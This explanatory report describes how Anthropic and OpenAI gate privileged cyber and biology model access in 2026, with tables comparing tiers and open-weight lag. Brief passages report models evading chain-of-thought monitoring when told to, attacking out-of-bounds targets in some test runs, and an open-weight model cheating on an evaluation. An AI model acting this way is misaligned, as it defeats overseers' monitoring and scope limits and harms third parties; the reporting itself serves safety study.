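# Capability gaps between enterprise and public AI model tiers, and their effects on safety

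## What model tiers are and how they arose

A tier is a level of access to an AI company's models that determines who may use them, what the models will do and on what terms. Anyone who signs up for ChatGPT or Claude without special approval, whether free or paid, is on the public tier. OpenAI and Anthropic also run privileged tiers for users approved by the company or a government. These users get a stronger model or fewer safeguards, chiefly for work in cybersecurity and biology. The capability gap is the difference between what users of two tiers can get done.

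The split exists because the same skill can serve both defenders and attackers. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser is useful to the people who repair the browser and to people who want to break into it, and both may type the same request. A provider that looks only at the request has to help both or refuse both, but one that also knows who is asking can sometimes tell them apart. Tiers concern only who may obtain a given capability. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that debate about releasing AI confuses this decision with a separate one about how capable a system may become.

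### How people reach a model

Most people use AI models through a chat website or app, where the provider decides nearly everything, including which model answers, what standing instructions it follows and how many messages a user may send. Programs send requests to the same models through an API (application programming interface). A bank that builds a customer-service assistant this way writes its own instructions and designs its own screens. The model still runs on servers that the provider or a cloud partner controls, so every request can be checked, counted or refused.

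An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, people can download and run without the developer's supervision. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. As Toh and Jain point out, it loses these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. The new holder can train the copy further, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. A company therefore cannot run tiers on a model whose weights it has published, because everyone with the necessary hardware has access to the top tier.

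*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which only credentialed researchers could download frontier models that exceed a safety threshold, an arrangement based on medical archives such as the UK Biobank. This would control who receives the first copies, but preventing leaks would then depend on the recipients' security, and nobody can recall a leaked copy.

### A different model, different safeguards, different terms

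The plainest difference between tiers is the model itself, as in ChatGPT. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while subscribers can choose stronger models, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. When GPT-5.6 was new, in July 2026, OpenAI kept its flagship, Sol, for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026); Luna was the version for speed. The Decoder, a technology news site, found the difference in quality obvious in its own testing and observed that many people assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT."

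Safeguards can also differ between everyday users. OpenAI estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the topics the user raises and the times of day they are active. If the user appears to be under 18, it adds protections against content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult misjudged as a minor can have these protections removed by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document.

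In June 2026 Anthropic applied the same principle to far more dangerous abilities. It released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two differ mainly in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those in forbidden areas. For Fable 5, these areas were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user got a notice. This fallback is softer than refusal. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A gap that exists only because the provider blocks some requests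 for one group is a safeguard gap.

Tiers also differ in price, quotas, speed, and what happens to the user's data. Since September 2026, OpenAI has allowed Plus subscribers up to three hours a day with its voice model GPT-Live-1, while the $100 Pro plan allows 15 hours with the same model and the $200 plan has no limit. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Mythos 5.2 at double the normal price.

The terms on data directly affect safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring business customers to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. One reason was to catch attacks that operate across many requests, which are hard to trace without stored traffic. Some vetted security customers who already had an exemption may keep it for Mythos 5.2.

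These differences are worth separating because a method that closes one may not close another. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It can close a safeguard gap, because the model already has the ability and only the safeguard blocks it, but it cannot give Luna the abilities of Sol. Users can get around a gap in quotas by paying more or using more accounts.

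### Why "enterprise" does not mean "privileged"

Most "enterprise" plans do not give customers a privileged model tier. GPT-6 Pro comes with the Business and Enterprise plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, but it also comes with the Pro plan that costs $100 a month, so a freelancer can be on the same tier as a large corporation.

The corporation also cannot simply pay to move to a higher tier. Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity, verifies users' identity and purpose and then relaxes safeguards for them. OpenAI warns customers that a contract or purchase does not by itself guarantee admission, and users without approval get the standard safeguards.

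Some individuals do get access. A bug bounty hunter, who earns rewards by reporting security flaws, can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with an ordinary Pro subscription, using a government photo ID and perhaps a selfie. OpenAI considers individuals for the lower level of Daybreak if they have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key.

Even inside an approved company, most staff may stay on the public tier. Anthropic advises administrators to give access to security teams and other employees who do security work, and to assign "No grant" to everyone else. Being an organization matters at the higher levels, for which neither company accepts applications from individuals. But a customer's tier depends on vetting, not on how much the customer spends.

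### From staged release to structured access

Most of the ideas behind these arrangements date from before 2025 and now count as history because models were far weaker then. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, which it believed would write less convincing fake news. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) judged model size a very imprecise way to control use. The small versions were also worse at harmless tasks, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

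Shevlane called this approach selective disclosure, in which the developer decides which information to publish and which to withhold. He objected that with software there is no right amount to publish. Microsoft researchers had faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it.

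Structured access, the alternative that Shevlane described, lets people use a model without giving them a copy of it. It needs two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose, and which capabilities are available. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around those rules by altering the system or building their own version. Both are easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe.

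GPT-3 was the early example, offered by OpenAI from 2020 through an API to users it had approved. OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe. It banned spam and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. These rules distinguished between uses more than between users, but Shevlane also mentioned in passing that a developer could offer "tiered access for different types of actors." He raised the criticism that structured access puts power in the hands of AI developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets access to what.

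In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) called for a field of study on "model access governance", or how companies decide who can use their models and in what ways. They broke access into three elements: the aspect of the model offered (such as its weights or training data), the type of access (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying the model) and the group that receives it. They warned that loose access could make models easier to jailbreak and let unsecured copies spread permanently, while tight access could block valuable uses, delay safety research and leave decisions about advanced AI in few hands. They also criticized earlier research for focusing on public access and neglecting access for governments, outside auditors and companies' own staff.

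A second paper, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024), applied the argument to the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. It found access decisions "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation." Anthropic's framework had just begun to mention a "tiered access system." OpenAI's framework included restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

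Kembery and Reed's remedy included an Access Assessment Matrix, in which a company assesses the risks and benefits of giving each type of access to each group of users. The company might conclude, for instance, that a government safety institute may have the weights, trusted researchers may fine-tune the model through an API, and the public may use a chat window. It would also commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking each type of access. The proposal rested more on argument than evidence, as they conceded that data on the risks and benefits of different arrangements was generally lacking, and they did not test the matrix on a real release.

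### The turn of April 2026

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added further levels for people willing to prove that they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

On April 7 Anthropic went further and decided not to offer its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Other paying customers did not get access. On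 Amazon's cloud, only organizations on an initial allow-list could use the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

OpenAI had already vetted users of GPT-3, but Anthropic was now keeping a leading company's strongest model off the general market on security grounds while chosen organizations worked with it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had never before published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, without also making the model commercially available. Anthropic gave no date for wider release but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

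Anthropic widened access within weeks, announcing on June 2 that it was extending the project to approximately 150 new organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Fable 5 followed later that month and gave the public a model of the same class with classifiers around it. The tiers available to Anthropic's customers had differed by model, but now they differed largely in their safeguards.

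This arrangement raises two worries that need separate answers. One is displacement, in which people who can't get what they want from the public tier may use open-weight models, jailbreaks or a gray market that resells access against the provider's terms, and do the same harm with less supervision. The other is concentration of risk, in which a growing share of the remaining danger may come from the small group with special access, through misuse, theft or accident.

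## How the major labs sort their users

How serious these two worries are depends on how hard it is to get into a privileged tier, what changes once a user gets in, and how much the provider can still see. Anthropic first chose its privileged users and later moved to applications. OpenAI took applications from the start and later added stricter levels.

### Access by invitation

Anthropic picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Besides the companies already named, Project Glasswing began with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. These organizations build or protect software that much of the world relies on, so a single repair can protect many people who never use the model. Open-source maintainers could request access through a separate program.

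Anthropic expected members to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage break-ins to find weak points. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies meter use.)

The first agreements also had confidentiality terms. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that partners had wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings, and that some feared attackers would target them. In May Anthropic loosened the terms. Partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms. A flaw that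 a partner finds in shared software remains dangerous to everyone outside the program until somebody passes the finding on.

The June expansion brought in companies from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). For the next round, Anthropic planned to favor essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

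### One model under two names

Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made a different kind of sorting possible, in which classifiers hand some Fable requests to Opus 4.8. At launch, they did this in under 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. It also blocks other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next, because models of this class can carry those out too.

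In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It decided this was no longer enough because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The test used candidates from unpublished work by the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and accepted that this was too broad so that it could release Fable sooner.

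The distillation classifier guards against attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers. Anthropic had found such attempts on a large scale, and argued that the resulting models could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. Blocking these attempts also protects Anthropic's business, so the company would have reason to do it even if the safety argument were weak.

Vetted users get safeguards lifted only in their own field. Glasswing members received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate biology program for a small number of researchers at life science organizations, who would get the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards in place. Someone who was admitted by mistake or stole an account would then have safeguards lifted in only one dangerous field.

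### From invitation to application

Glasswing relied on invitations, so it could not grow indefinitely. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted defenders fewer blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised to add Mythos-class models to the program.

Anthropic also tried restricting the model's outputs, which reduces the need to vet each user. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a security tool in which Mythos 5 returns only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch for it. A person has to approve each fix, and the model rejects requests to carry out an attack. Professionals who need more have to apply to the verification program.

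In October Anthropic rebuilt the program around three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.) Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access. The public versions of Anthropic's models block most cyber work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three tiers include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, so the tiers differ mainly in what they still block.

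An applicant opens Anthropic's verification portal, links the account they want to use, and applies. Someone who uses Claude through another company's coding tool needs an enrollment link from that company first. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* limits this route to Defense Access and Red Team Access.

Some blocks apply even to members. Cycode, a software security company that joined the program, describes two categories in Anthropic's rules. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic does not unlock them. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, have clear defensive purposes, and verified members can get access to them.

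### What changed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept the basic design for the November pair but changed several details. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but they send flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Life science researchers can apply to their own verification program. Anthropic had also revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to flag fewer harmless requests.

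The cyber fallback has therefore not changed since June, while Fable has improved twice, so a flagged user now loses more capability than before. Opus 5.5, a stronger public Anthropic model, would be an awkward substitute because, with its safeguards off, it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. A public model can thus catch up with a recent restricted one, and it then needs its own blocks.

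### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's program had three levels in May 2026. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders had the same model with Trusted Access for Cyber, under which classifiers triggered fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained that model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

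OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between default and trusted access with a publicly known flaw in web software. The user asks for a working demonstration of an attack, with documentation. At the default level, the request triggers a warning, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. With trusted access, the model writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

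The user then asks for a test against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses and offers to help the user check systems they own. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for live targets and verifies it on the practice server.

The request for a live test doesn't show that the user has permission to attack that site. At the top level, protection against unauthorized attacks therefore comes largely from safeguards outside the conversation, such as customer vetting, agreed limits on use, and monitoring. OpenAI still blocked some activities for defenders with trusted access, including credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of third parties' systems.

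### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI reorganized the privileged levels into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for penetration testing, exploit development and similar jobs. It introduced a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Red at the same time.

The two levels change different layers of protection. Blue removed the system-level checks that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's training alone, so it still refuses some requests even without those checks. Red offered a model with different training.

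OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test in which the distinction made a large difference to how often models responded to advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
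| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

This means approval for Blue gives a user hardly any more access to the most dangerous functions. Blue may still be useful for the routine defensive work OpenAI recommends it for, which the test did not cover.

Applicants describe their organization, its security skills, the work they want to do and the workspace they expect to use. OpenAI weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favors applicants whose work protects others, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

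Individuals must be at least 18. Besides the identity check and the hardware key, they must turn on an account security mode that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text. This guards against someone who steals an approved user's password. In August OpenAI described both levels as open to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though some have Red as an exception.

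Once a customer is approved, its administrators must still choose which employees or software projects may use Daybreak. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user also has to turn on a control that is off by default. Members may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Security vendors that want to do so need the separate partner program described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

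Daybreak covers only cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI has a specialized model called GPT-Rosalind.

### A Critical model for the general public

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, put more strain on this system. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High in cybersecurity, and Astra was the first model to reach Critical. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can, without human direction, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that it found two such flaws during testing and combined them.

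Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off the public market, but OpenAI only delayed Astra's release to add safety measures. A limited set of Daybreak organizations got the model first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and API developers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. At launch, Astra would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

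The rating also affected people who don't do security work. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, including long jobs unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may get a chance to review the flagged action, but tasks run through the API stop without that option.

Astra also has what amounts to a tier below the public one. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not explain what gets a user flagged, whether OpenAI tells them, or how they can contest the flag.

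In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorized vulnerability research, which also has the Critical rating. At first only selected Red customers could use it, and by default their API requests had to come from approved networks. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes OpenAI's test of whether the model would keep to its assigned targets. OpenAI gave the model a difficult task in an environment with other services that were easy to break into. Without safety instructions, the model attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it included the instructions. The test addresses a risk that vetting customers cannot remove, since a model may exceed its assigned targets even when the customer is honest.

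The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. Red members can get reduced refusals on both. Blue members get the same safeguards on them as the public and must use the older GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna to get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, so this difference may be temporary.

### What the companies keep and watch

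Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also covered traffic that reached its models through other companies' clouds. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. The records would help Anthropic catch attacks and identify harmless requests that the classifiers had wrongly flagged.

Many businesses would rather not have a provider keep their prompts and answers after processing them, so they may ask for an arrangement called zero data retention. By November, Anthropic described its 30-day retention period as a default. It was preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated safety monitoring there. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may continue using Fable 5.2 with zero data retention.

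Under that interim arrangement, classifiers can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but Anthropic has no stored traffic from these customers that it could search for an attack spread over many requests.

The same gap exists for some privileged users because the Cyber Verification Program requires data retention but honors existing exemptions, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models, can join the program only if they have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

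OpenAI customers approved for Daybreak have to arrange zero data retention separately if they want it. To use GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero data retention, they must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

OpenAI also monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, by both the public and vetted customers, for harmful actions that the user never requested. But part of OpenAI's safety work depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers instructed it to, though OpenAI also found that it broke safety restrictions less often overall.

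### How access ends

Access can end when a customer misses a requirement. OpenAI gave existing individual members of Daybreak until October 1 to meet the new account-security rules or lose access. Access can also end when the provider retires a model. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027. An administrator can withdraw an employee's permission at any time.

The process for removing customers is less clear. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak explains at length how to get access and which uses break the rules, but it does not describe how the company investigates a suspected violation, whether it suspends the customer in the meantime, or how the customer can appeal. These details matter to a hospital or power company that builds its defenses around the model.

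A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored them. Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos and the public lost access to Fable, so being vetted did not guarantee continuous service.

### Google, Microsoft and the cloud platforms

Google has sorted its users by when they get access. When it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, it gave the model to vetted cybersecurity defenders first, as Riley notes. Such a head start gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before others get the same tool, but its value shrinks once everyone has the model.

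Google and Microsoft also take part in Anthropic's system. Both were founding partners of Glasswing and sell Claude models through their clouds. Their cloud customers still have to go through Anthropic's vetting if they want fewer cyber blocks. A Google Cloud customer has to link their project to Anthropic's portal and apply there, and a Microsoft customer has to link their subscription.

### Tiers that ration capacity

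Some tiers reflect limited computing capacity rather than danger. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. Customers who paid by usage, through the API or certain Enterprise plans, had full access from the first day. Subscribers to the Pro, Max and Team plans, and to Enterprise plans with a fixed price per seat, had Fable at no extra cost only through June 22. Anthropic planned to remove Fable from those plans on June 23 and charge for it separately until there was enough capacity to include it again.

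By November, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 to Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users, but not to free users, so the plan did not permanently divide subscribers from customers who pay by use. Prices had also fallen. For a million tokens, Mythos Preview had cost $25 for input and $125 for output. Mythos 5 brought this down to $10 and $50, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

Price can also keep out defenders who would pass every check. Small open-source projects and local governments often maintain important systems on small budgets. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to such groups and to critical-infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits.

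### The tiers compared

These were the main arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI in late November 2026.

| Provider | Tier | Entry condition | What it unlocks | Monitoring and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public (Fable 5.2) | Paid plan or API account | Full model, except that many cybersecurity and biology requests go to Opus models | Classifiers; 30-day retention by default, with some exemptions |
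| Anthropic | Defense Access and Red Team Access | Application and verification | Fewer cyber blocks on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models | Retention required unless the organization has an exemption |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Vetted organizations, including former Glasswing members; not through third-party platforms | Fewer cyber blocks on the same models, under separate terms | Retention required unless the organization has an exemption |
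| Anthropic | Life Sciences Verification Program | Application by life science researchers | Adjusted biology safeguards | 30-day retention by default on Fable models |
| OpenAI | Public | Ordinary sign-up; stronger models need a paid plan | General models with standard safeguards | Monitoring of all tool use by Astra; stricter refusals for flagged users |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Approved organizations, or adults with a paid plan, identity check and hardware key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Account monitoring; zero data retention needs separate approval |
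| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Approved organizations, with stronger verification | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including GPT-6.2 | Account monitoring and tighter access controls |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval plus separate approval for the model | OpenAI's specialized model for authorized vulnerability research | Approved networks for API use; Private Safety Processing for projects with zero data retention |

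## How large the gap is and what defenders gained from it

The size of privileged users' lead depends on the task and on which model theirs is compared with. On ordinary coding, they have almost no advantage over someone who pays for Fable, but on exploit writing their advantage can be total. The comparison may be with a public version of the same model, an open-weight competitor, or a model that a lab has yet to release.

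### Two versions of one model

For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic tested the model with its classifiers switched on, and it made no progress on writing exploits or on longer attacks. Since Mythos 5 is the same underlying model, the classifiers account for the whole difference between Fable and Mythos on these tasks.

The test setup made this gap look as wide as possible. Nobody tried to get around the safeguards, so the result applies to users who ask openly and give up when blocked. Anthropic had also turned off the fallback to Opus 4.8 that most users get. For those users, the gap is the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which this test did not measure.

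A later test compared levels of access to Opus 5.5 on the 50 tasks of CyScenarioBench. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt for users outside the Cyber Verification Program. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 tasks. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards.

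On this benchmark, most of the gap lies between two groups of vetted users. OpenAI's test of Daybreak Blue and Red showed the same pattern. But the safeguards evidently treat nearly all of these tasks as attacks. Defense Access is meant for jobs such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins, so users with that access may benefit a good deal in ways that CyScenarioBench cannot measure.

A safeguard gap lasts as long as the safeguards hold and the company keeps them. Anthropic could close it in a day by switching off a classifier, but a competitor without access to the model has to train its own, which takes months.

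### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models as a time lag. They take a leading open-weight model, find the first closed model that reached about the same score, and count the months between the two.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging from beginner level to work for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's main example has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

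The leading open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks, but on the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

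AISI considers the range result the weaker evidence because it tested models on fewer ranges than short tasks. A model that stops partway through a range may lack hacking skill, or it may be bad at long tasks. The ranges also had no active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so its results may slightly understate their ability.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own evaluations of GLM-5.2 and also found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI placed its overall ability near that of an older model, GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In its full assessment, CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

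Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a newer estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Epoch compares models on an index that combines many results into one score, with a separate version for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | What it compares | Lag |
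|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |

These estimates roughly agree on the size of the lag but not on whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI saw it shrink in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag on the general index of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, while Epoch's figures suggest the opposite. The organizations used different tests and partly different models, so the table is not reliable evidence of a trend.

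Epoch's cyber figure also depends on the date it is counted back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models from six to seven months before their October newsletter, which means late March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's own release would instead give January or February, nearer to Opus 4.6.

A lead measured in months is hard to interpret when the frontier moves unevenly. AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The true ratio was probably larger after April, because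 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing.

Open-weight models partly offset this gap with lower prices. One run of AISI's main range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make many more attempts with a cheaper model.

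High scores can also overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks, but in a separate evaluation it broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

### What the labs have not released

Outsiders know least about the models that labs use internally before selling them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic began using an early snapshot of Mythos Preview to search open-source software, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which reposts the company's own text. Selected organizations got the model about two months later, and the public got a model of the same class, with safeguards, about four months later.

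In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or give dates that could be used to measure the gap, and they are withholding their methods.

It is hard to say how large a gap this implies. Two labs reached such results independently, which suggests real ability rather than luck. But a model already on sale might have done the same with enough computing time and expert guidance, and nobody outside the labs can test this without knowing the methods.

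### How long the Mythos lead lasted

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. The table lists events from Anthropic's first internal use of it to the arrival of models with similar abilities.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic uses an early snapshot internally | About 2 months before |
| April 7 | Selected organizations get Mythos Preview | |
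| April | GPT-5.5 makes a comparable jump in AISI's tests | Less than 1 month |
| Early June | Fable 5 gives the public a model of the same class, with classifiers | About 2 months |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | Just over 4 months |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 4½ months |

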